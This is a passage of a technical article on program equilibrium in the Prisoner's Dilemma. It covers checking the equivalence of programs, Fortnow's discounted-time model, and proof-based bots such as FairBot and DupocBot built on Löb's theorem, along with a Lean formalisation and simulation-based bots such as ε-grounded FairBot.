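Random tests work well for programs that only do arithmetic. Ibarra and Moran's *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs* covers programs that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, without branches. One such program might compute (x + y)(x − y) and another x² − y². Expanding both formulas would show that they are equal, but for some short programs the expanded formula is exponentially long.

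Their method instead subtracts one program's output from the other's at random inputs. If the programs aren't equivalent, this difference is a polynomial that is zero at only a small share of the points in a large enough range. The numbers can become enormous, so the method keeps only their remainders after division by a random number. The test always accepts equivalent programs, and repeating it makes the chance of accepting programs that aren't equivalent as small as desired.

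The method needs a wide range of inputs because different formulas can agree on a few of them, as x² and x do on 0 and 1. When inputs and intermediate results are limited to a finite number system, such as arithmetic with only 0 and 1, checking equivalence is NP-hard again. Most players also need branches to choose between C and D, so this test would suit only parts of their programs.

A computer can decide with certainty, and in almost linear time, whether two *deterministic finite automata* are equivalent. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. The state it is in when the input ends determines its answer, here C or D.

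John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published the standard algorithm in 1971. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009), in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, describe it and a version that stops at the first difference:

1. Put the two starting states in one group, since equivalent automata must behave alike from there.
2. If one state in a pair gives C and the other gives D, stop: the automata differ.
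3. For each possible symbol, find the states that follow the pair. If they are in different groups, merge the groups and examine the new pair in the same way.
4. If there are no pairs left to examine, the automata are equivalent.

Suppose one automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and cooperates with texts of even length. The other counts symbols in a cycle from 0 to 3, and cooperates at 0 and 2. The algorithm pairs even with 0, odd with 1, even with 2, and odd with 3. The next symbol leads back to even and 0, which are already in the same group, so the algorithm stops after examining four pairs, which cover infinitely many inputs.

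Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so two automata with n and m states allow at most n + m − 1 merges. With k possible symbols, the total work is close to k(n + m). *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) finds that a simpler version, which records pairs instead of merging groups, works well in practice on graphics processors.

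Finite automata also have a perfect normaliser. Among all automata with a given behaviour, only one has the fewest states, if we ignore state names. A computer can find it from an automaton with n states and k input symbols in time roughly proportional to kn log n.

However, an automaton can't be a CliqueBot. To accept exactly one text of L symbols, it needs at least L + 2 states: one for each number of correctly read symbols, from 0 to L, and one for texts that have already failed to match. If its own text lists every state, that text is longer than L symbols, so the automaton doesn't accept it. A tournament for automata would have to compare them itself and give both players the result.

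Equivalence is harder to check for *nondeterministic* automata, which can be more compact. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts an input if at least one path leads to acceptance. It can need exponentially fewer states than a deterministic automaton with the same behaviour. Almeida and colleagues note that deciding equivalence for nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

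### Predicting one move

A program that only needs to know its opponent's move against it can run the opponent, which takes about T steps if the opponent halts within T steps. Some opponents are faster to predict. For example, a glance at DefectBot shows that it will defect.

No method is much faster for every opponent. This follows from the reasoning behind the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Roughly, the theorem states that computers can answer more questions when they have substantially more time, because some questions that can be answered in T steps can't be answered in far fewer.

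Suppose a predictor could work out the move of any opponent that halts within T steps, and always did so in far fewer than T steps. A program could then run the predictor on its own source code and make the opposite of the predicted move. This program would also halt within T steps, yet the predictor would be wrong about it, so no such predictor can exist. The argument resembles the one about Spoiler, but it concerns time instead of decidability.

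An opponent can make its move slow to predict by computing for a long time before choosing. A player with more time can still predict the move by running the opponent's program to the end. If two players have the same time limit, they can't both predict each other this way, because each would have to finish running the other and still have time to respond.

### When computation time reduces the payoff

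Howard's step limit treats a program that finishes just in time as perfect and one that needs a single extra step as a failure. In *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow objects to such cutoffs because people don't go from happy to miserable when a computation takes 61 minutes instead of an hour. Economists usually assume that a payoff loses a fixed fraction of its value for each unit of delay, and he applies the same rule to computation steps.

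Fortnow's program game builds on this idea and lets players submit any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A player whose program takes t steps receives the base-game payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. A player whose program never makes a move receives 0. If only one program halts, its player receives the best payoff its move could have earned, discounted for its own running time. Base-game payoffs can't be negative, because a player could reduce a negative payoff's size by delaying.

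Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A million steps then reduce a player's payoff by one millionth, and about 693 billion steps halve it. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take nearly 12 minutes to run that many.

His folk theorem covers any joint plan for the players' moves that gives each player, on average, at least as much as they can secure when the opponent sees their move before responding. The plan may correlate the players' random choices, for example by tossing one coin to decide both moves. If the game also meets the condition below, then for any ε above 0 there is a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives each player within ε of the planned payoff. In this equilibrium, players choose their programs at random, and the programs combine their random strings to coordinate.

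Each program first compares the opponent's text with the text it expects. If they differ, it runs the opponent's program to find the opponent's move, then makes the move that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. If the opponent's program runs forever, both players get 0.

The condition is that the game must have a *non-empty interior*: each player must have some outcome that pays more than their minimum. Fortnow shows why with this game:

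| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3. They could play (U, L) half the time and (D, R) half the time. But player 1 can get 1 by playing U immediately, and no outcome gives player 1 more than that. Time spent comparing texts would only lower player 1's payoff, so player 1 would submit a program that moves at once.

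For player 2 to get about 3, that program must sometimes play U and sometimes D. Player 2 then does better with L, which gives a payoff of 5 instead of 4 against U and the same payoff of 1 against D. But if player 2 plays L, player 1 would rather always play U. So no equilibrium gives payoffs close to 1 and 3, however small the cost of each step.

The same model also creates equilibria in some games that otherwise have none. In one of Fortnow's examples, each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and players who tie get 50 each. Without programs there is no equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's solution, each program names 1 if the two programs' texts match. If they don't, it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher. A player who deviates either loses or runs forever, and gets 0 either way,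 while players who keep to the agreed programs get almost 50 each.

### How much checking cooperation can pay for

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have something to gain from checking. If CliqueBot takes t steps to recognise its copy, each player gets 3δᵗ, while a player who switches to another program still gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore an equilibrium as long as 3δᵗ ≥ 1, or

t ≤ ln 3 / (−ln δ) ≈ 1.0986 / 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.1 trillion steps.

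If comparing texts takes 10 steps per bit, a billion-bit program uses 10 billion steps and each player gets 2.97. The limit would be a program of about 110 billion bits, or nearly 14 gigabytes. A Turing machine with a single tape would have a much lower limit, on the order of a million bits, because it has to move back and forth between the two texts, so the number of steps grows with the square of their length.

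The limit also depends on the ratio of the two payoffs. Adding 100 to every payoff would change the ratio from 3/1 to 103/101 and reduce the limit to about 20 billion steps, although it would make no difference in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A player loses more from each step of delay when immediate defection already yields 101.

Players' computers may also differ in speed, so *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) allows each player a separate discount rate. In the paper's example, both players lose half their payoff after one second, but one computer performs a million operations per second and the other a trillion. The slower player therefore loses about a million times more per step. If the slower player loses one millionth of the payoff per step, the check is worthwhile for that player only if it takes at most about 1.1 million steps, so the shared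 program can have at most about 110,000 bits. The other player's faster computer doesn't raise this limit, because both players must find the check worthwhile.

With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² for both players, the different kinds of sameness have very different costs. The payoffs below are what remains of 3 after the check, assuming 10 steps per bit for comparing or fingerprinting texts and 10 steps for each symbol in each state of an automaton:

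| What the program checks | Can a program check it? | Example | Payoff left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same text** | yes, with certainty | a billion bits | 2.97 |
| **Same text, at a distance** | yes, with a tiny risk of error | a billion bits, of which the servers exchange 129 | 2.97 |
| **Same behaviour, finite automata** | yes, with certainty | a million states each, 256 symbols | 2.98 |
| **Same behaviour, limited inputs** | yes, but the time can grow exponentially | all texts of up to 3 characters, 1,000 steps per run | 2.81 |
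| **Same behaviour, limited inputs** | in principle only | all texts of up to 66 characters, 1,000 steps per run | practically 0 |
| **Same behaviour, all inputs** | not in general | any general-purpose language | – |
| **Opponent's move against this program** | yes, by running an opponent that halts | 100 billion steps | 2.71 |

The fourth row is feasible only because hardly any useful program fits into three characters. The last row assumes that the opponent isn't running this program in turn. Fortnow uses the example of chess, where searching every line of play would take more computation than winning is worth, so a sensible program examines a few promising moves and estimates the rest. Similarly, a program that has to predict an opponent without running it to the end must use something about how that opponent works, such as a short proof that it will cooperate.

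## Proving what the opponent will do

CliqueBot cooperates only with a copy of itself because a copy is certain to make the same move. But the opponent affects CliqueBot's payoff only through its move, so a program can instead search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The opponent's code can then be completely different, and the two programs can treat everyone else differently. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program doesn't have to settle every case. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't.

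### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues call such a program FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent plays C against FairBot": play C
    otherwise: play D
```

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. FairBot refers to itself, which the recursion theorem allows. This version of FairBot is an idealisation, since a search through infinitely many proofs never ends if no proof exists. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) therefore lets FairBot consult an oracle that determines whether a proof exists.

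As long as PA proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, whose move is easy to prove, and defects against DefectBot.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, which makes the conditions circular. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% guessed that both programs defect.

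### Löb's theorem

Write □p for the sentence "PA has a proof of p". A proof is a finite text with a code number, so □p is itself a sentence about numbers, and PA can reason about it. Martin Löb proved this theorem in 1955:

If PA proves "if □p, then p", then PA proves p.

The sentence "if □p, then p" just means that a proof of p in PA can be trusted, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only if PA can also prove p. If p is "0 = 1", for example, the sentence means that PA never proves 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

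The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Suppose PA proves "if □p, then p".

1. There is a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if □Ψ, then p".
2. Suppose PA has a proof of Ψ. It then also has a proof of "if □Ψ, then p". PA can verify its own proofs, so it has a proof of □Ψ as well, and the two together give a proof of p. PA can carry out this whole argument itself, so PA proves "if □Ψ, then □p".
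3. Combined with the assumption, this means that PA proves "if □Ψ, then p".
4. That sentence is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
5. PA can verify this proof too, so it proves □Ψ. By step 3, it proves p.

Critch and colleagues compare the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy and mention a story by Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

### Two FairBots with different texts

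Suppose two programmers write FairBot independently. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues prove both in five steps:

1. From the code, PA proves "if □B, then A" and "if □A, then B".
2. So PA proves "if □A and □B, then A and B".
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B. PA proves this as well.
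4. So PA proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The argument uses the programs' texts only in step 1, to establish that each program cooperates if a proof exists. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and LaVictoire and colleagues stress that the programmers don't have to coordinate beforehand. The FairBots can even search for proofs from different axioms, provided both sets include a common core for which the argument works.

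FairBot also removes the ambiguity in Rubinstein's rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot replaces "my opponent plays C" with "there is a proof that my opponent plays C", which makes mutual cooperation the only possible outcome when both players follow the rule.

### Limited proof budgets

A real program has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot with a proof budget k:

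```
DupocBot(k), reading opponent:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof of
        "opponent plays C against DupocBot(k)"
    if the search finds one: play C
    otherwise: play D
```

DupocBot is unexploitable, whatever its budget. It plays C only after finding a proof that the opponent plays C, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does play C. So if two DupocBots cooperate, they form a program equilibrium.

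Whether they cooperate depends on the budget. With k = 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot fits into ten characters. Critch and colleagues are confident that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are enough in any reasonable proof language to prove what a constant program does.

For two DupocBots, the proof requires a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length, which Critch (2016) provided. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a sentence that mentions the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". In the form used by Duclaux and colleagues, the theorem is:

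Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some number, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then, for every k above some threshold, p[k] has a proof of at most k characters.

DupocBot meets the condition because it plays C whenever it finds a proof that its copy will play C. Two DupocBots with the same budget therefore cooperate if the budget is above the threshold.

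The required proof fits within every sufficiently large budget k because one general argument covers all budgets. Adapting it to a particular k mainly requires writing out k, which takes only 30 binary digits when k is a billion, so the proof grows far more slowly than the budget. The theorem doesn't say how large k must be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

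Critch's result also covers pairs with different code and different budgets. Critch and colleagues say, roughly, that DupocBot cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for a short proof of this. The programs may also randomise. If each cooperates with probability q once it finds a proof that the other does so with probability at least q, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 80% if q is 0.9.

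The original proof of the bounded theorem had a gap. Levine reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the gap while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

### A fixed proof system, checked by computer

Critch and colleagues left their proof system partly unspecified. They assumed, for example, that it can verify a proof with a second proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues instead use one specific system, S, and prove that it has the properties they need. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the moves C and D. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

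The theory is written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, following definitions and statements that the human authors designed. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs.

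About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can verify its own proofs using proofs of limited length. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols in S, then S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is weaker than the bound proportional to n that Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. It is no help in practice, though, because n¹⁶ is already 10³² when n = 100. A threshold calculated from this bound could be enormous, even if the true one is modest.

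Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and mistakenly state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects is easy to turn into a proof of the "if" statement it searches for, which makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

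### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof that the opponent plays D, plays D if it finds one, and otherwise plays C. With large budgets, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, just as a proof of cooperation exists for two DupocBots.

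Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same large budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests they make opposite moves. However, the proof checker both programs use treats C and D as different symbols, so swapping them in a proof might make it invalid or change its length.

In S, the swap is harmless. The only special axiom about the two moves states that one of them is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome then follows in four steps:

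1. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot plays C against DupocBot". CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot plays D against CupodBot".
2. Swapping C and D, and with them the two programs, turns each sentence into the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would play D although DupocBot had found a proof that it plays C. S is sound, so this is impossible.
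4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot plays D and CupodBot plays C.

In S, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0 at every budget. In a proof language where one move takes more symbols to write than the other, the swap could change a proof's length, and the argument would need revising.

### When a failed search is hard to prove

Another program, CupodTrollBot, searches with budget k for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

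DupocBot(k) is a different text, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates with it. If DupocBot could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, it would cooperate too, and each player would get 3. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that the two texts match, so DupocBot has to prove that no such proof of up to k symbols exists. Proving that the texts differ is easy but not enough, because if S were inconsistent, it could also prove that they match. To rule this out, DupocBot needs a proof that S contains no contradiction of about that length.

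S can prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols, but the resulting proof would be exponentially longer than k. DupocBot needs one that fits into k symbols. (If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts symbol by symbol instead, a record of the comparison would be a short proof of its move.)

Duclaux and colleagues show with another program that a failed search can't always have a proof within its own budget:

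```
AntiBot(k), reading opponent:
    search for a proof, of up to k symbols, of "AntiBot(k) plays D against AntiBot(k)"
    if the search finds one: play C
    otherwise: play D
```

Suppose AntiBot plays a copy of itself. If its search found a proof that the copy plays D, both would play C, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot plays D. This shows that when a search fails, there isn't always a proof of at most k symbols of what the program does as a result. If there were, the search would have found the proof that AntiBot plays D. The argument resembles the one behind the time hierarchy theorem, with proof length in place of computing time.

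AntiBot shows that some failures have no proof within the budget, but it doesn't settle whether CupodTrollBot's failure is one of them. Duclaux and colleagues connect this question to what they call the *bounded consistency problem*. Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, S can't prove that Con(n) is true for all n, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that these proofs must be at least as long as some fixed positive power of n. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough to prove Con(n).

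If DupocBot can find its proof about CupodTrollBot within k symbols, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols for n slightly below k. A proof that DupocBot succeeds for large k would therefore solve the bounded consistency problem. Until then, we know only that both programs cooperate if the proof fits, and that otherwise DupocBot gets 4 and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Twelve programs in the Lean library form 78 pairings, including each program with its copy. The outcome is proved for 69 of these pairings, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

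Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for the second test, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. This lets it cooperate with FairBot and with copies of itself.

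No stronger system of this kind is available with one shared budget. Duclaux and colleagues find that a PrudentBot with budget k cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself if the proofs of failure fit into k symbols. Otherwise, both pairings end in mutual defection.

### Equilibria among eight programs

To see which programs players would choose, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the outcome of every pairing in a set of eight. Each program can read its opponent's full code (they study partial information separately). Apart from CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, the set contains four programs that run the opponent against test programs:

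- TitForTatBot makes the move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot.
- DBot makes the opposite of the move that the opponent makes against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

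Their payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Lowering every payoff by 1 changes neither the equilibria nor how a population evolves, so the numbers here are still based on 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Players may choose their programs at random, and the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 3 each. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 2.5 on average. In the third, both always defect and get 1 each.

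Only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot appear in the fully cooperative equilibria. These are the payoffs to the program in each row when it meets one of the three:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any of these three** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **OBot** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **DBot or EBot** | 4 | 0 | 0 (or 3) |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

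The entry with two values depends on the bounded consistency problem. DBot, for example, cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues assume that such proofs don't fit within the length limit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

No program scores more than 3 against DupocBot, whereas DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits TitForTatBot. DefectBot gains from entering if CooperateBot's share is above 2/3. If CooperateBot's share is exactly 2/3, OBot gains from entering if TitForTatBot's share is above 2/9. DupocBot's share must therefore be at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them.

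Duclaux and colleagues also simulated *replicator dynamics*, a model of evolution in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of all eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, and in 955 it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

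When the team added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The second program cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about proofs of failure, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

These results make cooperation look easier to reach than with CliqueBot, but they depend on the initial mix of programs. Random starting shares usually give DupocBot plenty of copies and other cooperators to meet, whereas a lone DupocBot among DefectBots gets a payoff of 1, like everyone else. The payoffs also leave out the computation needed to search for proofs. Including it would put DupocBot at a disadvantage to programs that move at once.

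### Proofs compared with matching texts

Searching for a proof can take a very long time. CliqueBot's check takes time proportional to the length of its text. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every text of up to k characters in alphabetical order, so its search time can grow exponentially with k. In Fortnow's model with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², checking for cooperation was worthwhile for up to about 1.1 trillion steps. Even at one step per candidate, this would cover only proofs of up to 38 bits, or less than five characters. Against DefectBot, DupocBot has to try every candidate before it can defect.

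Duclaux and colleagues accordingly never run the proof searches in their library. They work out mathematically whether each would succeed.

The theorem does not depend on the order of the search, however. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if both tried the proof of their own cooperation first. Existing proof software also uses better methods than alphabetical order, and the researchers conjecture that two DupocBots could find mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

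CliqueBot's guarantee requires only a correct comparison of texts, while DupocBot's depends on the soundness of its proof system, which that system can't itself prove. Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano Arithmetic is sound, but an opponent could exploit a bug in the proof checker. DupocBot also learns little from a failed search, because the opponent may be about to defect or may be a cooperator whose proof is one symbol over the length limit.

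In return, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that its author has never seen. It loses some of this advantage when speed matters, because the proof's details depend on how both programs are written. A programmer who wants DupocBot to try the right proof first has to know roughly what the opponent's code will look like. Critch and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the freedom to write programs differently and the speed of checking them.

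## Simulating the opponent or measuring similarity

DupocBot has to prove something about its opponent's code, which may be hopeless if the opponent is, say, a large neural network. It is often easier to run the code and see what it does. The simplest program of this kind, call it CopyBot, runs the opponent on CopyBot's own text and makes the same move:

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    play opponent(MY PROGRAM)
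```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But two CopyBots never make a move, because each must first simulate the other, which means running the same program on the same text again, without end.

### Ending the simulation at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld solves this problem with a program that occasionally cooperates without running anything:

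```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: play C
    otherwise: play opponent(MY PROGRAM)
```

When two copies meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies this move, and so on up to the actual players. Both players therefore always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat in the repeated game, with the simulation one level down serving as the previous round.

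Let m be the expected number of simulations in the chain. With probability ε there are none. Otherwise there is one, plus however many the simulated program starts. So m = (1 − ε)(1 + m), which gives

m = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.01, a chain averages 99 simulations. Much longer chains are rare, since the probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

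*A failed solution to open-source game theory* nevertheless lists long run times among the program's weaknesses. How serious this is depends on how one program runs another. At 1,000 steps per level, an average chain takes about 100,000 steps, which would reduce the payoff in Fortnow's model by only a ten-millionth if δ = 1 − 10⁻¹². But if each program has to interpret the next one at half speed, the work doubles with every level, and the expected time is infinite for any ε up to 1/2.

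### How large ε can be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p when it reads ε-grounded FairBot's text. The opponent can't tell whether it is in a simulation, because it reads the same text either way. So ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

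(1 − p) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, every p gives it 3. If ε is above 2/3, DefectBot gets more than 3. Two copies are therefore an equilibrium exactly when ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. The players can also choose different values in this range, and one of them can choose 0, which makes that player's program CopyBot.

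Unlike DupocBot, ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.01, it gets 0.99 against DefectBot, which gets 1.03. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would get 4 by defecting.

In return, ε-grounded FairBot responds only to the opponent's moves, not to how its code is written. It also responds mildly to small deviations. If an opponent cooperates 95% of the time, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates about 95% of the time too, and both get 2.90. CliqueBot would always defect against the same opponent.

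### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates both others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. The expected number of simulations is 2(1 − ε) at the first level and 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and it keeps growing with each level if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations". Let h be the probability that a program eventually makes a move. The program either moves at once, with probability ε, or needs both of its simulations to finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the program makes a move only about 1% of the time.

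Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one of the others, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. Simulating one random player and copying its move sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This works because a player can punish a deviator by defecting, even without knowing who deviated.

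Simulating the opponent fails in the earlier three-player game, where player 1 has to punish either player 2 or player 3. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have deviated, or may only be punishing player 3. To find out who defected first, player 1 needs a record of what everyone did.

Cooper and colleagues obtain such a record by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. In the version with shared randomness, all programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

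1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, play an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the list without its first number, then without its first two, and so on until T numbers are gone.
4. Treat the results as the record of T rounds of a repeated game, and choose a move accordingly.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts with 0.62, 0.35 and 0.08. Then T is 2, because two numbers come before the first one below ε. Simulated programs that start from 0.35 count 1, and those that start from 0.08 count 0. Each simulated program has a lower count than the program that simulates it, so the tree of simulations has at most T levels.

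The tree still contains so many copies of the same simulation that the expected running time is infinite for small ε. A program can avoid this by storing and reusing each result. The expected time is then at most polynomial in 1/ε, provided the rule in step 4 is fast.

### Which payoffs simulation can support

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs when the programs share a source of randomness. The programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimax value, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Tennenholtz's theorem allows only independent random choices, though it also covers payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value.

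If each program has its own private list instead, the result depends on the game. The folk theorem still holds for independent random choices when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, and so does the three-player game in which full cooperation gives everyone 6. In that game, player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses up to 6 when the others respond. The others notice the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so cooperation is stable if 5 < 6(1 − ε), or ε < 1/6.

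In other games, private randomness isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Defecting in return doesn't reduce the 14, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. The other two therefore have to hire lawyers together, which is difficult when their random numbers are independent.

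A pirate can exploit this by defecting only when its own count is high:

1. Let t be the largest number that pirate 1's count reaches with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its count is t or more.
2. Pirate 2's simulations reveal this only if pirate 2's count is at least t + 1. Let b be the probability of that.
3. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains at least 4 × 3/4 × (1 − b) from unpunished defections and loses at most b to the lawyers. Defecting is unprofitable only if b is at least 3/4.
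4. Pirate 2 could then do the same with t + 1. To prevent this, pirate 1's count would have to reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the largest number it reaches that often.

Programs that use the others' code only by running it therefore cannot sustain full cooperation here, unless they threaten to run forever. Tennenholtz's shared program text makes full cooperation possible because it detects any change of program with certainty.

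An agent may also learn too little from a single simulation if its opponent randomises. In another example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 returns $4 with probability p, it gets p(6 − 4p) dollars on average. This is $2.25 at p = 3/4 but only $2 at p = 1, so player 2 gains by sometimes keeping everything. If player 1 sends the money only when player 2 returns $4 in two independent simulations, player 2 gets p²(6 − 4p) on average, which is highest at p = 1. Player 1 can safely run two simulations here because player 2's program always returns the money without simulating anyone.

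### Which robust programs cooperate with one another

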